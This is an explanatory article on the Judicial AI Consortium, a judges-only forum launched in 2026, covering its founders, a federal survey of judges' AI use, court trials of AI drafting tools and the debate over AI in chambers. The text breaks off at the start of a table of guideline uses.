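# The Judicial AI Consortium and the debate over judges' use of AI

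## The Judicial AI Consortium: founders, purpose and meetings

The Judicial Artificial Intelligence Consortium (JAIC, pronounced "Jake") is a forum, open only to American judges, for discussing artificial intelligence. Three judges launched it on 23 January 2026: Maritza Dominguez Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado; Xavier Rodriguez, a federal district judge in Texas; and Scott Schlegel, a state appeals court judge in Louisiana. Law360's *Judges In Colo., La. And Texas Launch Judge-Only AI Forum* and the founders both describe the forum as educational.

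Most of the discussion concerns generative AI, software such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini that produces text or other content in response to a written request. Lawyers took to these programs quickly. Some judges have followed eagerly, while others have not adopted them at all. JAIC is a voluntary group with no official power, but its founders have publicly taken a side in the debate over whether judges should use AI in their work and who should set the terms.

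### The founders and their courts

The United States has a federal court system and a separate one in each state. Federal courts hear cases under federal law and certain disputes between citizens of different states. State courts hear most other cases, including most criminal prosecutions, divorces and custody disputes. In both systems, a case normally starts in a trial court, and the losing side can appeal to a higher court.

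The federal trial courts are the district courts, which cover 94 districts. The president appoints district judges for life with the Senate's consent, and they preside over trials and give final judgment. District judges appoint magistrate judges for renewable eight-year terms. Magistrate judges handle much of what happens before trial, such as disputes over which documents one side must give the other, and they can decide a whole civil case if the parties agree. Rodriguez is a district judge in the Western District of Texas, and Braswell is a magistrate judge in the District of Colorado.

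Schlegel belongs to the Louisiana Fifth Circuit Court of Appeal, one of five state courts that hear appeals from Louisiana's trial courts. It is easy to confuse with the United States Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, a federal court in New Orleans that hears appeals from the federal district courts of Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas. Of the two, only the federal court can overturn Rodriguez's rulings. Press accounts blur the two courts. Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?* (2026) placed Schlegel on "Louisiana's circuit court", which could mean either one, and Sherman, in *Judicial AI Consortium Aims to Set the Record Straight on AI*, used "Appeals", as in the federal court's name, instead of "Appeal". Smith and Sanders (2026) began *AI in the Judiciary*, an episode of their Texas Appellate Law Podcast, by clearing up the confusion with Schlegel, but their show notes linked to the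 federal court's social media pages. The title page of Schlegel's *AI in Chambers* (2025), a guide he wrote for other judges, has the correct name.

Before becoming a judge, Braswell handled complex commercial cases and helped found a small Denver firm that later merged with a national one, according to *Maritza Dominguez Braswell*, a profile by IAALS, a legal research institute at the University of Denver. In 2019 the Colorado Attorney General made her his deputy for civil litigation and employment. She told Smith in *The New Legal Skill Set*, an interview for the blog of the litigation software company Everlaw, that her interest in legal technology goes back to the small firm. Its cases about mortgage-backed securities required lawyers to review large numbers of loan files, and the firm worked with a technology company on databases and decision trees that cut the review from years to months.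 Around 2015 or 2016 the firm also looked at AI research tools but found them too undeveloped to adopt. She now co-chairs her court's AI committee and teaches a university course on how technology might change the delivery of justice.

Schlegel told Smith and Sanders that he worked as a financial adviser for about ten years and studied law at night, then defended companies in product liability suits, then spent about five years as a prosecutor. The inefficiency of the courtroom annoyed him enough that he quit and ran for judge, and he won a trial court seat in 2013. He replaced the book in which a clerk wrote down hearing dates with an online calendar that let lawyers choose their own dates and cost about $150 a year. He was holding pretrial conferences over Zoom years before the pandemic. After about a decade, he moved up to the appeals court. He has also chaired an AI task force for the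 Louisiana Supreme Court, and The Geek in Review's *Bot Overlords, Deepfakes, and the Weight of the Robe* (2026) also introduced him as a podcaster and Substack writer.

Schlegel says Rodriguez is the oldest of the three and cites him as proof that a judge late in his career can handle AI tools as well as anyone. In Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026), Rodriguez called courts "woefully deficient" in vetting AI products and in training judges to use them. He had taken a free introductory course from the National Center for State Courts, a nonprofit that supports state court systems, and recommended it to judges new to AI.

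### From a newsletter to a forum

Braswell had the idea for the consortium. She writes a monthly AI newsletter for judges, which she started because she was already reading about the technology and thought colleagues with less time might want to know what she learned. Judges wrote to thank her after every issue. But she told Sherman that a newsletter is "just one judge's perspective", and she wanted to learn from other judges as well as inform them.

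Braswell first looked at existing groups. The Sedona Conference, a legal research body with a working group on AI, and various American Bar Association committees bring people together to discuss the subject, but most such groups mix judges with practising lawyers. Educational programmes for judges alone did not concentrate on AI. Braswell told Smith that judges often hold back in mixed company because somebody might take a remark out of context to suggest that a judge leans a certain way. For example, if a judge admitted to trusting a chatbot's summary, a lawyer who heard it could cite the admission in a motion. ABA Journal's *New group focuses on judges' use of artificial intelligence* reported a further reason from her, that very few places are open only to judges and include those from every jurisdiction, both state and federal.

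So she called Schlegel, who had spoken alongside her on panels about AI, and Rodriguez. Both liked the idea, and by her account JAIC was running within a couple of weeks.

### What JAIC is for, and what it cannot do

Schlegel announced the forum in a Substack post, which Uniman (2026) quoted at some length in *LTSF Newsletter*, a digest for legal technology startups. The post describes JAIC as judges-only, judge-led and educational, with "No hype. No speculation. No policy advocacy." JAIC's stated goal is for judges to learn from one another and talk candidly across courts and jurisdictions.

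JAIC issues no rules and has no authority over courts. A judge who leaves one of its sessions convinced that nobody should paste sealed documents into a chatbot can forbid her own staff to do so and argue for the same rule among her colleagues, but JAIC gives her no authority to do more. Courts make their own rules. Rodriguez told Law360 that each of the 94 federal districts is responsible for its own AI policy. The states vary just as widely. California directed its 58 superior courts to write policies on generative AI for judges and staff, while the Circuit Court of Cook County in Illinois had yet to offer its judges any guidance as of June 2026. Some JAIC members surely help write such policies, but they do so on behalf of their courts. Braswell, for instance, co-chairs a committee that deals with AI in her district.

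All three founders favour careful use of AI. Schlegel wrote an open letter asking judges across the country not to issue orders that forbid lawyers to use generative AI or require them to disclose it, arguing that existing rules already covered the problem. In *Judges On AI*, Braswell argued that judges will not be able to contain a technology they do not understand, and that understanding it requires using it. Judges can join JAIC without agreeing with any of this, but because the founders lead its first sessions, discussion may well start from their assumptions, and judges who oppose any use of AI in the courts may never join.

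JAIC is separate from the AI Policy Consortium for Law and Courts. Thomson Reuters (2024), the company behind the legal database Westlaw, announced that consortium in June 2024 as a joint project of its research institute and the National Center for State Courts. The AI Policy Consortium includes law firms, academics and technology experts, and it trains clerks, court reporters and interpreters as well as judges. It also offers courts policy recommendations and white papers, according to the National Center for State Courts' *Our Mission & Members*. JAIC is only for judges and stays out of policy, but the two groups share some people. Braswell, for example, has spoken at a Thomson Reuters webinar that the AI Policy Consortium presented.

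### Meetings and membership

Judges join through a website, aiforjudges.com, which had a few articles and a sign-up link when Schlegel described it to Smith and Sanders in March 2026. Members then receive invitations by email. Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Beyond the Anecdotes*, a summary of a webinar on judges' use of AI, calls JAIC (spelled "JAKE") a secure platform, which sounds more like software than the meetings the founders describe.

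More than 100 judges from around the country attended the first general meeting on 25 February 2026. Between general meetings, JAIC holds informal sessions of 30 to 45 minutes that the founders call pop-ins. About 20 judges came to the first, which Schlegel thought a perfect number. Judges don't have to prepare and can just listen. One judge leads each session. The three founders, who make up JAIC's Executive Council, led the first three, and they planned for Judge Samuel Thumma of Arizona to lead the fourth in May. Thumma has since retired after twenty years on the bench and now directs the Arizona Supreme Court's Center for Forensics and Artificial Intelligence, according to Pemberton (2026), in *Insights from The Judicial Perspective on AI and Legal Technology*.

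JAIC does not record its sessions, so what the public knows about them comes from the founders' descriptions. Schlegel wants judges to feel free to "ask stupid questions", such as whether another court has an AI policy and, if not, why not; which products it uses and with what settings; whether AI can help people who come to court without a lawyer; and whether a particular use goes too far. He also wanted members to bring up AI problems from their own courts as they arose. In the Thomson Reuters Institute podcast *How a new judicial consortium plans to address the impact of AI* (March 2026), all three founders discussed their early priorities, public trust, and the need for clear limits on AI in judges' offices.

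More than 200 judges had joined the consortium by the end of March 2026. In an interview shortly before the May pop-in, Braswell told Smith that it had about 300 members, and Rodriguez told Law360 at the start of June that about 350 judges had joined. Thomson Reuters' undated profile *The Hon. Maritza Dominguez Braswell* puts membership at more than 400. All members are judges in the United States. Judges from abroad have asked to join, but the founders have turned them down for now.

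These figures come from the founders or from a profile of one of them, and they count sign-ups, which take a judge very little effort, rather than attendance. Braswell expected two or three pop-ins a month with 10 to 20 judges at each, or at most 60 places a month. If all 400 members wanted a place, each would get one about every seven months. The general meetings can hold many more people, but a session with a hundred judges is a poor place to ask stupid questions.

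By the spring, about 40 members had volunteered as "Contributors" to help run JAIC, and they were due to meet in May to choose its next projects. One idea was a resource bank containing JAIC's own material and a wider collection from elsewhere. A general meeting was also due in April, but there is no public account of that meeting, of what the Contributors decided, or of whether the resource bank exists. All three founders spoke to Axios in July about the need to educate judges, but no details of JAIC's meetings or output in the second half of 2026 are public. This may not mean that the forum is any less busy, since its founders designed it to leave few traces.

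### AI in the judge's office and AI in the filings

A judge's office and its staff are together called chambers. The most important staff are usually the law clerks, lawyers who research and draft for the judge and are often recent graduates. Judges vary widely in how much they delegate to clerks. Some write their own opinions from scratch, while others edit a clerk's draft. This long-standing delegation matters to the debate over AI because defenders of the new tools often compare them to a junior clerk, whose work a judge appreciates but does not trust.

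A general chatbot such as ChatGPT generates answers from statistical patterns in its training text, sometimes with the help of a web search. A legal AI tool such as CoCounsel or Lexis+ AI uses the same kind of model but can also draw on a database of real cases and statutes. Schlegel has long said that chambers would not adopt AI until it was built into products that courts already trusted, and he told Smith and Sanders that this was now happening. He also warns judges against using free versions of chatbots and prefers paid enterprise versions, partly because of what may happen to the information a user types in.

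Braswell thinks many of the mistakes arise because people commonly expect these programs to give a fixed answer, as a calculator does, or to retrieve a document, as a legal database does. Their output is probabilistic and can be wrong while looking entirely right. The best-known failure is the hallucination, in which an AI tool presents false content as fact. In law, this is typically a nonexistent case with a plausible name and citation, or a real case with an invented quotation.

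By July 2026 Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, had identified more than 1,700 cases involving hallucinated material, Axios reported. The month before, a federal judge in Mississippi punished four lawyers and cancelled a civil trial because both sides had cited fake cases. A federal judge in Michigan said the government had probably cited an AI-generated case in an immigration matter, but she imposed no penalty.

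In each of these examples, someone appearing before a judge made the error. A court can respond by striking out the filing or sanctioning the lawyer, and the opposing side has every reason to look for mistakes. When the error is in the judge's own order, these protections are absent or come late. "When we sign an order, if there's something wrong in it, that's the law," Schlegel told Axios. The parties must obey the order unless the judge withdraws it or a higher court intervenes, and other courts may rely on it in the meantime.

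By March 2026, Schlegel knew of three instances in which judges had issued rulings containing AI errors. In two, federal judges had to withdraw opinions that contained mistakes after their staff used generative AI without telling them. In the third, a Georgia state judge signed a lawyer's draft order without checking it, and the order cited hallucinated cases. In many state courts, the judge announces a ruling and tells one side's lawyer to write it up, so a lawyer's unchecked chatbot output can become a court order even if the judge never uses AI.

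Some judges now read filings and drafts more suspiciously. In a panel discussion that Pemberton wrote up in November 2026, Judge Willie Epps, a federal judge in Missouri, said he and his staff examine filings "with a critical eye, even from the top law firms". Now that his clerks use AI, he is also harder on their drafts.

The rules for the two settings are also separate. Many of the best-known AI rules are standing orders, which are a judge's general instructions to everyone who appears in that judge's court. They govern what lawyers and self-represented litigants file but don't cover work in chambers, so a judge can require every lawyer to disclose the use of AI while the judge's own clerks use it without a written policy.

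Opinion divides most sharply over judges' own use of AI, with three main positions. The founders of JAIC hold that judges may use AI if they stay in control, which means thinking the case through first, checking what the tool produces and answering for the result. Others would keep AI out of casework altogether, however careful the judge. A middle group would accept its use only under binding official rules, rather than leave the matter to each judge's discretion or to a voluntary forum.

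## How American judges use AI in their work

Most of the federal judges who answered a survey in December 2025 had tried an AI tool at work, but fewer than one in four used one every week, and only two used AI to draft orders, opinions or anything else they filed in a case. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports these results, the best evidence so far on how common AI use is among judges. In Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools*, Linna, a law professor at Northwestern University, said that to his knowledge nobody had surveyed a random sample of federal judges on the subject before. The survey closed five weeks before JAIC launched, so the forum cannot have influenced the answers.

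### The federal survey

The researchers listed 1,738 active federal judges: 630 district judges, 612 magistrate judges, 319 bankruptcy judges and 177 appeals judges. They left out the Supreme Court and judges on senior status, a form of semi-retirement. They randomly selected about 29% of each group, which kept the groups in proportion and gave a sample of 502. On 2 December, they emailed each judge in the sample a five-minute questionnaire. By 19 December, after three reminders, 112 judges (22.3%) had replied. Four of them wrote only to say that they did not use AI in their work.

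The first question covered how often judges used each of twelve products at work. LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026) classifies each judge by the tool they used most often. By that count, 5.4% used one daily, 17% weekly, 19.6% monthly and 19.6% rarely, while 38.4% never did. In total, 69 judges (61.6%) used at least one, including 22 who chose "rarely".

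Judges preferred legal AI tools to general chatbots. About 38% had used the AI research features in Westlaw, and six judges used them every day. About 29% had used ChatGPT at work, none of them daily. One judge had tried Claude, and none had used Harvey or Legora, which are sold mainly to law firms. Judges used AI more in their private lives, where 38% used it daily or weekly, and those who used it privately were more likely to use it at work. The association was moderate (a Cramér's V of 0.355, where 0 is no association and 1 is a perfect one). Some judges kept the two apart, including one who was happy to ask a chatbot who was starting for a football team that week but "won't go anywhere near it for deciding cases".

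### What judges and their staff use it for

Legal research was the most common use, reported by 30% of judges, followed by document review at 15.5%. About 7% used AI to draft documents outside their cases, such as letters and articles. Only two of the 110 judges used it to draft case documents, and three used it to edit them. Many of the answers under "other" were unrelated to deciding cases. One judge, for example, had asked Copilot for some history before a talk by a jurist from a small foreign country.

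Five judges said they used AI to "inform decisions" and two said they used it to "make decisions". The questionnaire had no question about what those two meant. Jaitley and colleagues also sorted the tasks into broader categories, and 10.9% of judges fell under "decision making", but that category includes preparing questions for a hearing, so the figure is not the share of judges who let AI decide cases.

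Press coverage can make drafting with AI seem more common among judges than the survey suggests. *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings* (Wu, 2026), a Washington Post story about the survey and several court trials, described the methods of three judges, all of whom used AI to help draft rulings or orders. One of them, Rodriguez, does so only after he has reached a judgment. Wu was writing about early adopters. Judges may also have under-reported drafting in the survey, because the questionnaire arrived at the end of a year in which two federal judges had publicly withdrawn opinions over AI errors.

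Law clerks and other staff seem to use AI somewhat more than judges do. About 40% of judges said that others in their chambers used it for legal research, and 45% said that nobody else there used it. But the judges were reporting on other people, and a few said they did not know. Jaitley and colleagues think judges are more likely to underestimate their staff's use than to overestimate it. This seems right, since in both of those withdrawn opinions the judge had not known that anyone had used AI. One judge described a clerk who finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question, and ten of the eleven cases the tool cited were fake.

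### Chambers policies, training and attitudes

Judges set their own rules for their staff's use of AI, and some judges chose each of the options in the table. The table shows the share of judges who chose each option and a rule that one of those judges described.

| Policy on staff use of AI | Share of judges | One judge's actual rule |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted and encouraged | 7.4% | AI may not generate the content of orders or opinions |
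| Permitted | 25.9% | Clerks may research with AI, but it may not reason or write for them |
| Discouraged but not formally prohibited | 17.6% | Research only, and staff must verify the sources independently |
| Formally prohibited | 20.4% | Clerks may use Westlaw's AI for legal research and nothing else |
| No official policy | 24.1% | Staff may use Westlaw or Lexis products for research but not for drafting |

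The other 4.6% had nobody working in their chambers. Five judges chose five different labels for nearly the same rule, that staff may use AI for research but not to write. So the headline figures (a third of judges permit AI and a fifth prohibit it) probably exaggerate how much chambers differ in practice. But they do differ. One judge who prohibited AI made an exception only for things like birthday poems, while another had no objection to AI or any other source, including a phone call to a cousin, as long as the result was correct. Only 6.7% of bankruptcy judges formally banned AI, compared with about 26% of both magistrate and district judges.

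The 38.4% of judges who never used AI include some who would have liked to. One wanted to use the AI in Lexis or Westlaw but was not yet allowed to, and another wrote that their district had not yet received any approved tools.

About 45% of judges said their court administration had not offered them AI training, and another 16% were not sure. Of those who remembered an offer, roughly three quarters had attended. District judges were the least likely to have attended training, at 16.7%, compared with 40% of magistrate judges. Jaitley and colleagues take this as a sign of unmet demand, and several judges did ask for training in their comments. But the questionnaire had no question about whether judges wanted training, and the high attendance figure depends partly on memory, since judges who ignored an invitation may well have forgotten it.

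The judges who responded were almost evenly split between optimism and concern about AI's potential for the judiciary. Excluding the six appeals judges, 43 were optimistic, 44 were concerned and 15 were neutral. Magistrate judges leaned towards optimism (14 to 9), while bankruptcy and district judges leaned slightly towards concern.

The two camps' comments overlap a good deal. An optimist complained that self-represented litigants now used AI to produce long, sophisticated-looking pleadings that were often frivolous, and a judge who was "very concerned" still thought AI could help summarise motion papers. A judge with between 3,500 and 5,500 cases at any one time worried about being unlikely to notice a fake citation in a brief unless the opposing lawyer pointed it out. A neutral judge had heard from a colleague whose AI summary of a transcript included a witness who had never testified.

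### How far to trust the survey

The survey's answers are inconsistent on its main finding, how many judges use AI at work. On the first question, 38.4% of judges said they had never used any of the listed tools at work, but two questions later, 51% selected "I don't use AI in my work". Fifteen judges reported using a listed tool rarely (seven judges), monthly (five) or weekly (three), and then said that they did not use AI.

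Counting these fifteen by their second answer leaves 54 users out of 110, or 49%, which is less than a majority. Jaitley and colleagues suggest that the fifteen forgot, or used the tools so little that they did not count it. The researchers had also deliberately left "artificial intelligence" undefined, so each judge had to decide whether it covered, for example, the summary that Google puts above its search results. One judge, who had tried ChatGPT to learn how such tools behave, added, "I do not use it in my work," so whether that judge counts as a user depends on how the question is worded.

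A larger uncertainty comes from the 390 judges who never replied. Jaitley and colleagues give a margin of error of 9 percentage points, which would put the share of users between about 53% and 71%. That margin covers only the chance that a random sample has a different share of users than the population. It would be right if the 112 judges who replied were a random selection of the 502, but each judge chose whether to reply.

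The share of AI users in the whole sample of 502 judges could range from about 14% (69 judges), if none of the 390 who did not reply used AI, to about 91% (459 judges), if all of them did. Neither extreme is believable, but much of the range between them is consistent with the data. If the judges who did not reply used AI at half the rate of those who did, the share would be about 38%. AI users would be a majority of the sample only if at least 47% of the judges who did not reply used it.

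The bias could make the 61.6% figure too high or too low. Judges who are interested in AI may be more willing to fill in a questionnaire about it, and non-users may think it has nothing to do with them. The emails from the four who didn't answer the questions suggest this, and others in their position probably sent nothing. But a judge who uses AI quietly may not want to tell a researcher, even in confidence. The first effect seems likely to be stronger, so the figure is better treated as a high estimate than as a midpoint.

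Figures for each type of judge are even less reliable. Only six appeals judges replied, which gives a margin of error of 39 points even before allowing for non-response. The margins for the other three groups range from 14 to 17 points. Magistrate judges appear the most likely to use AI daily, but their figure of 12.5% represents only four people.

Rodriguez is an author of the survey and a founder of JAIC, so he has an interest in a finding that judges use AI and lack training. But only the Northwestern researchers could open the survey platform or see who had written what, and they gave Rodriguez and the other collaborators totals and anonymised answers. The questionnaire's welcome page named Linna and his Northwestern colleague Subrahmanian, not Rodriguez. Any influence he had would have been on the choice of questions and on interpretations such as the one about unmet demand. The article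 prints the questions and many of the judges' comments, including hostile ones, so readers can judge this for themselves.

### Thirteen early adopters

The AI Policy Consortium for Law and Courts, a joint project of Thomson Reuters and the National Center for State Courts (NCSC), held one-hour anonymous interviews with 13 judges in October and November 2025. It chose early adopters, ranging from trial judges to chief justices, from state and federal courts in ten states. NCSC's *Judicial use of generative AI* summarises the resulting report, "Judicial Use of Generative AI: Lessons Learned" (2026). Amy Cyphert, a law professor and co-author of the report, told WVU Today's *WVU legal expert finds judges cautiously adopting AI while guarding human authority* that people had been discussing the subject in the abstract, with little data on what judges did.

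All 13 judges used generative AI, mostly for low-risk tasks such as finding ideas for speeches, planning training events and transcribing meeting notes. Some had also tried it for summarising filings, thinking up questions for oral argument and, once they had decided a case themselves, drafting the opinion, according to Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*. Several compared it to a judicial intern and asked it only questions they already knew the general answer to. A few courts were using it to write first drafts of plain summaries of rulings for the public.

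Interviews like these can reveal what is possible and how a careful user thinks about it. A five-minute questionnaire would not have turned up the rule about only asking questions whose answers one already knows. But the interviews cannot show how common these practices are. All 13 judges insisted that a judge must remain the one who decides, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because few judges would tell an interviewer anything else and nobody compared their drafts with their final opinions to see how much the AI had contributed.

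The complaints are more informative, because enthusiasts have little reason to exaggerate them. Many of the judges had seen an AI tool direct them to a fictitious case or misdescribe a real one. Several had stopped using generative AI for legal research because checking the output took as much time as the tool saved. Yet research was the most popular use in the federal survey. The tools may explain the difference, since judges in the survey relied most on Westlaw, which links its answers to real cases. Or the two groups may have meant different things by "research". Many of the survey's judges wanted only a starting point on an unfamiliar subject, which takes less checking than a list of authorities to cite.

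### State courts

Most American judges sit in state courts, and there seems to be no random-sample survey of them. The closest is a survey of state, county and municipal courts published in July 2025, in which only 17% of respondents said their court was using generative AI (Thomson Reuters, 2025). Warren (2025), also writing for Thomson Reuters, reported from the same survey that some courts did not allow AI at all, though 55% of respondents expected it to have a high or transformative impact on their work. The 17% is not comparable with the federal 61.6%. The respondents included court staff as well as judges, and the figure describes courts, so it would not count a judge who uses ChatGPT independently in a court with no AI programme. The survey also came at least five months before the federal one.

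More recent figures come from individual states. In California, the news organisation CalMatters requested AI documents from the state's superior courts. Roughly a dozen of the 51 that had responded by May 2026 said they used AI tools from LexisNexis, Thomson Reuters or Microsoft, according to LAist's *California judges are testing a new AI clerk*. Adoption has been much faster in New Jersey, where the courts started with 11 pilot users of an AI tool in early 2025 and now have more than 2,000, according to MLex's *How 3 Courts Are Approaching AI Adoption*. A judge there said that most of his colleagues had first reacted with fear.

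### Court trials of AI tools

Several courts are testing Learned Hand, a product named after an American judge that combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google into what the company calls an AI clerk. The largest known trial began at the Los Angeles County Superior Court in February 2026 and is due to last a year. KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026) reported that about six civil judges have access to it. They and their research attorneys use it for research, summaries of motions and help with tentative rulings, the provisional decisions that California judges often issue before a hearing. The contract is worth about $314,000.

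It is unclear whether judges in the trial have used the tool on live cases. A court spokesperson told CalMatters that the judges were testing it on motions they had already decided, away from live cases, and that the court was months or years from adopting it. But the contract permits tests on live cases, and the court would not say whether litigants knew if the tool was being used on theirs. Judge Samantha Jessner, who is taking part, told Wu that she asks it for the controlling authorities on a subject, but did not say whether the cases were old or current.

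The contract also has a roadmap for testing the tool in criminal, family and probate cases. In criminal cases, the roadmap covers motions to suppress evidence and requests for relief after conviction. At a lunch in March, two judges told colleagues that the tool might one day help with petitions under California's Racial Justice Act, which lets people challenge convictions or sentences that they believe racial bias affected. Two judges who attended told CalMatters anonymously that they objected, and one called the idea "outrageous". The company and the court said they had no plans to use the tool for these petitions, though the court confirmed that the contract would allow it. Jessner herself had only recently learned that the tool might move beyond civil cases.

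Nearby Riverside County is running a smaller test of Learned Hand under a $10,000 agreement. Seven attorneys who assist its civil and probate judges use the tool, mainly for research memos and not for tentative rulings. In emails that CalMatters obtained, the company's founder, Shlomo Klapper, proposed starting with one common civil motion and then expanding quickly. He asked the court which motions were most burdensome, and it named disputes over discovery and attorney fees. For criminal work, the court suggested the cases with the largest paper records, such as death penalty habeas petitions, in which prisoners challenge their convictions or sentences.

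The Michigan Supreme Court signed a contract for the tool in August 2025 after a pilot in which its staff compared the tool's output with the court's own work from past cases, according to a press release from Learned Hand (2025). This is a sensible test, because the court already knew what a good answer looked like, but the press release doesn't include scores or the number of cases. The company told Wu that trial courts in ten states also used its product.

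Florida's 14th Circuit, a state trial court, is testing AI tools on old and active cases. Its chief judge, Christopher Patterson, told Wu that the preliminary results were "very positive" and that editing a draft always took less time than starting from scratch. He gave no figures for the time saved or the errors found.

None of these courts appears to have published results since. The Los Angeles court reviews its trial every quarter and says it applies the standards it would apply to a law clerk, including accurate research and neutral writing, but it would not describe its criteria for expansion in detail. Riverside's chief executive said his court had not set any criteria for expansion. Learned Hand says it tests for accuracy and bias, but as of May it had not published the results. For now, the evidence that the tool works well in court comes from Learned Hand and the courts that chose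 to try it.

There is less public information about the federal courts. *Judges increasingly using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings* (2026) reports that LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters have contracts to supply AI tools to the federal judiciary. Several judges mentioned trials in their survey comments. One said that approved tools were still limited to certain judges or districts during a pilot programme. Another had banned generative AI in chambers until the testing ended and the Administrative Office of the US Courts, the agency that supports the federal judiciary, gave clear directions. A third had let clerks take part in a trial of CoCounsel, but prohibited it after they all agreed that the risks of using AI for case research and decisions outweighed the benefits. This is the only trial in these accounts that ended with a court user rejecting the product.

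Other federal judges have gone ahead with using AI. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) reported that Anthony Porcelli, a magistrate judge in Florida who calls himself "a little bit of a power user", recently used an AI tool during a hearing to research a question that had just come up. Ho and Martin (2026) argued in August, in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, that the options open to judges were all unsatisfactory. They want the judiciary to run its own secure system where judges could try the most advanced models.

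## The founders' case for AI under the judge's control

JAIC's founders would let judges use AI to organise the papers in a case, question the arguments and, within limits, help draft the ruling, as long as the judges stay in control. When Schlegel released *AI in Chambers*, he wrote that AI belongs "in the workflow, but not on the bench". He did not urge every judge to start using it, and he thought many might be right to wait.

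He told Smith and Sanders that his first rule of AI is "Don't use AI", meaning that judges should do their own job before they open a chatbot. He bases this on what he calls the social contract, the understanding that a human being will decide the disputes people bring to court. He doesn't object to two companies agreeing to let a chatbot arbitrate between them, but a defendant in a lawsuit never agreed to be there. He would hate for a parent to hear that they had lost their children because of Grok's answer, when Claude or ChatGPT might have given the opposite one.

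This argument rules out a chatbot as judge, which hardly anyone in American courts proposes, but leaves open how much a chatbot may do for a judge who still signs the order. The founders' conditions address that question, though the founders don't all apply them in the same way.

### Why they want judges to use AI

The founders' most practical reason is workload. In *AI in the Courts* (2025), a Texas Bar Practice training video, Rodriguez said that every type of case now comes with more data, which takes more time and money to review. He told Wu that an AI tool instantly produces a chronology that would otherwise take his law clerks 30 minutes to an hour.

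Judges without law clerks have more to gain from AI. Nichole Patton, a judge in Cook County, Illinois, told MLex that colleagues with no clerks were worried about reviewing a flood of filings, many of them apparently written with AI by self-represented litigants. Her court had not cleared its judges to use AI, so they have to read at their usual speed even though litigants can now produce pages much faster.

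Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) quoted Rodriguez saying that a ruling that took ten months could have gone out in two. The claim comes from an experiment he described for other judges in *Judging AI* (Rodriguez, 2025). The experiment used *La Union del Pueblo Entero v. Abbott*, a challenge to a Texas election law with about 80 witnesses, nearly 1,000 exhibits and more than 5,000 pages of trial transcript. After his court's IT department vetted Merlin, a company that sells document search software to lawyers, his chambers loaded the record onto Merlin's secure site.

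Rodriguez first compared an intern's summary of how kerbside voting works with Merlin's. The intern summarised one witness's testimony, while Merlin drew on several witnesses and produced a longer account within seconds. The intern's version was more focused, and Rodriguez thought it would have been more useful for pasting into an opinion. He found Merlin's better for locating evidence, since each statement linked to the transcript.

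Then, after he had published his ruling on the free speech claims, Rodriguez had the tool write up one of them, a challenge to the law's limits on paid canvassing. The tool ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. Only two or three of the 12 pages it produced were relevant. The rest covered other parts of the law and parties who had left the case. The tool also applied the legal standard that the plaintiffs wanted. Rodriguez had chosen the same standard, but he suspected that the tool had picked it only because the plaintiffs had filed more briefs.

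His second prompt was much longer. It asked only for facts, named the plaintiffs and listed the topics to cover. He got ten pages with specific and accurate examples, such as an organisation that had cancelled candidate forums.

The second result was impressive, but it doesn't show that a judge could have finished the case in two months. Rodriguez could write such a precise prompt because he had spent months on the case and already knew what a good answer would contain. He also asked for facts "showing how" the law had limited the plaintiffs' speech. That did no harm because he had already ruled, but an undecided judge would have received only one side's evidence. The test also covered only a small part of a lawsuit about two dozen provisions. Today's models would probably do better with the vague first prompt, but someone would still have to tell them which question the court has to answer.

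Edith Jones, a judge on the federal Fifth Circuit, later criticised Rodriguez's analysis in the same case and added a footnote about an interview in which he had told the Wall Street Journal about using AI on a Texas election case. She was not certain that it was the same case, but she wrote that the public must not perceive "that federal judges outsource our judgment to AI tools". In eDiscovery Today's *David Horrigan Highlights the Erroneous Thinking of a Luddite Judge* (2026), a commentator who has often appeared on panels with Rodriguez replied that he had turned to AI only after months of human work. That is true of the drafting test. But by Rodriguez's own account, his chambers had set up Merlin to find documents while they were writing the ruling, and he used its summary as a starting point for locating evidence. He did not leave the decision to AI, but his defenders overstate how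 separate the AI was from his work on the ruling.

Braswell puts more weight on explaining things to people who have no lawyer. *Reimagining justice* (Butler, 2026) reports that in every case with a self-represented litigant, she offers a plain-language summary of her written decisions, which she writes without AI. She uses AI for what she says aloud in court. If she has 15 minutes for a hearing and must explain something complex, it helps her turn legal terms into ordinary words. This is one of the safer uses under debate, because she has already done the reasoning and can see at once whether the simpler version is right.

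Braswell thinks staff will use AI even if it is banned. Employers introduce most office technology, but generative AI spread through workers who started using it on their own, whom she calls "shadow users". She considers a ban much riskier than a policy of limited use, because people who can use a tool openly can also discuss its mistakes. Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge in California who trains other judges on AI, told Bloomberg Government that student interns now arrive having learned to write with it.

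One of the two opinions that federal judges withdrew in 2025 partly supports this. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey blamed an intern's use of AI, which he said the intern's law school strictly prohibited. That rule did not stop the intern, though a law school's rule is easier to ignore than one from the judge the intern works for. Neals responded by banning AI in his chambers.

Rodriguez adds that refusing to use AI protects nobody, because lawyers will go on citing fake cases and judges without the tools will take longer to catch them. In his view, a lazy judge who might copy a chatbot's answer could always have copied the winning side's brief. He also finds it odd to trust judges with life-or-death decisions but doubt their ability to choose software. This last argument is weaker than it looks. Judges have that power partly because they give reasons in public and higher courts can review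 them, whereas nobody outside chambers sees what a judge types into a chatbot.

### The 2025 guidelines

Rodriguez and Schlegel, two of the founders, had put their conditions in writing before JAIC existed. *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (Dixon, Goddard and colleagues, 2025), published through the Sedona Conference in February 2025, gives guidelines for American judges. Rodriguez and Schlegel wrote it with three other judges, including Samuel Thumma of Arizona, and Maura Grossman, a lawyer and computer science professor. Braswell was not a co-author. The six wrote as members of an American Bar Association working group but spoke only for themselves. Schlegel told ABA Journal that lawyers had plenty of guidelines at the time, while judges had none.

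The guidelines list 14 possible uses, grouped here by area.

| Area | Uses |
|---|---|
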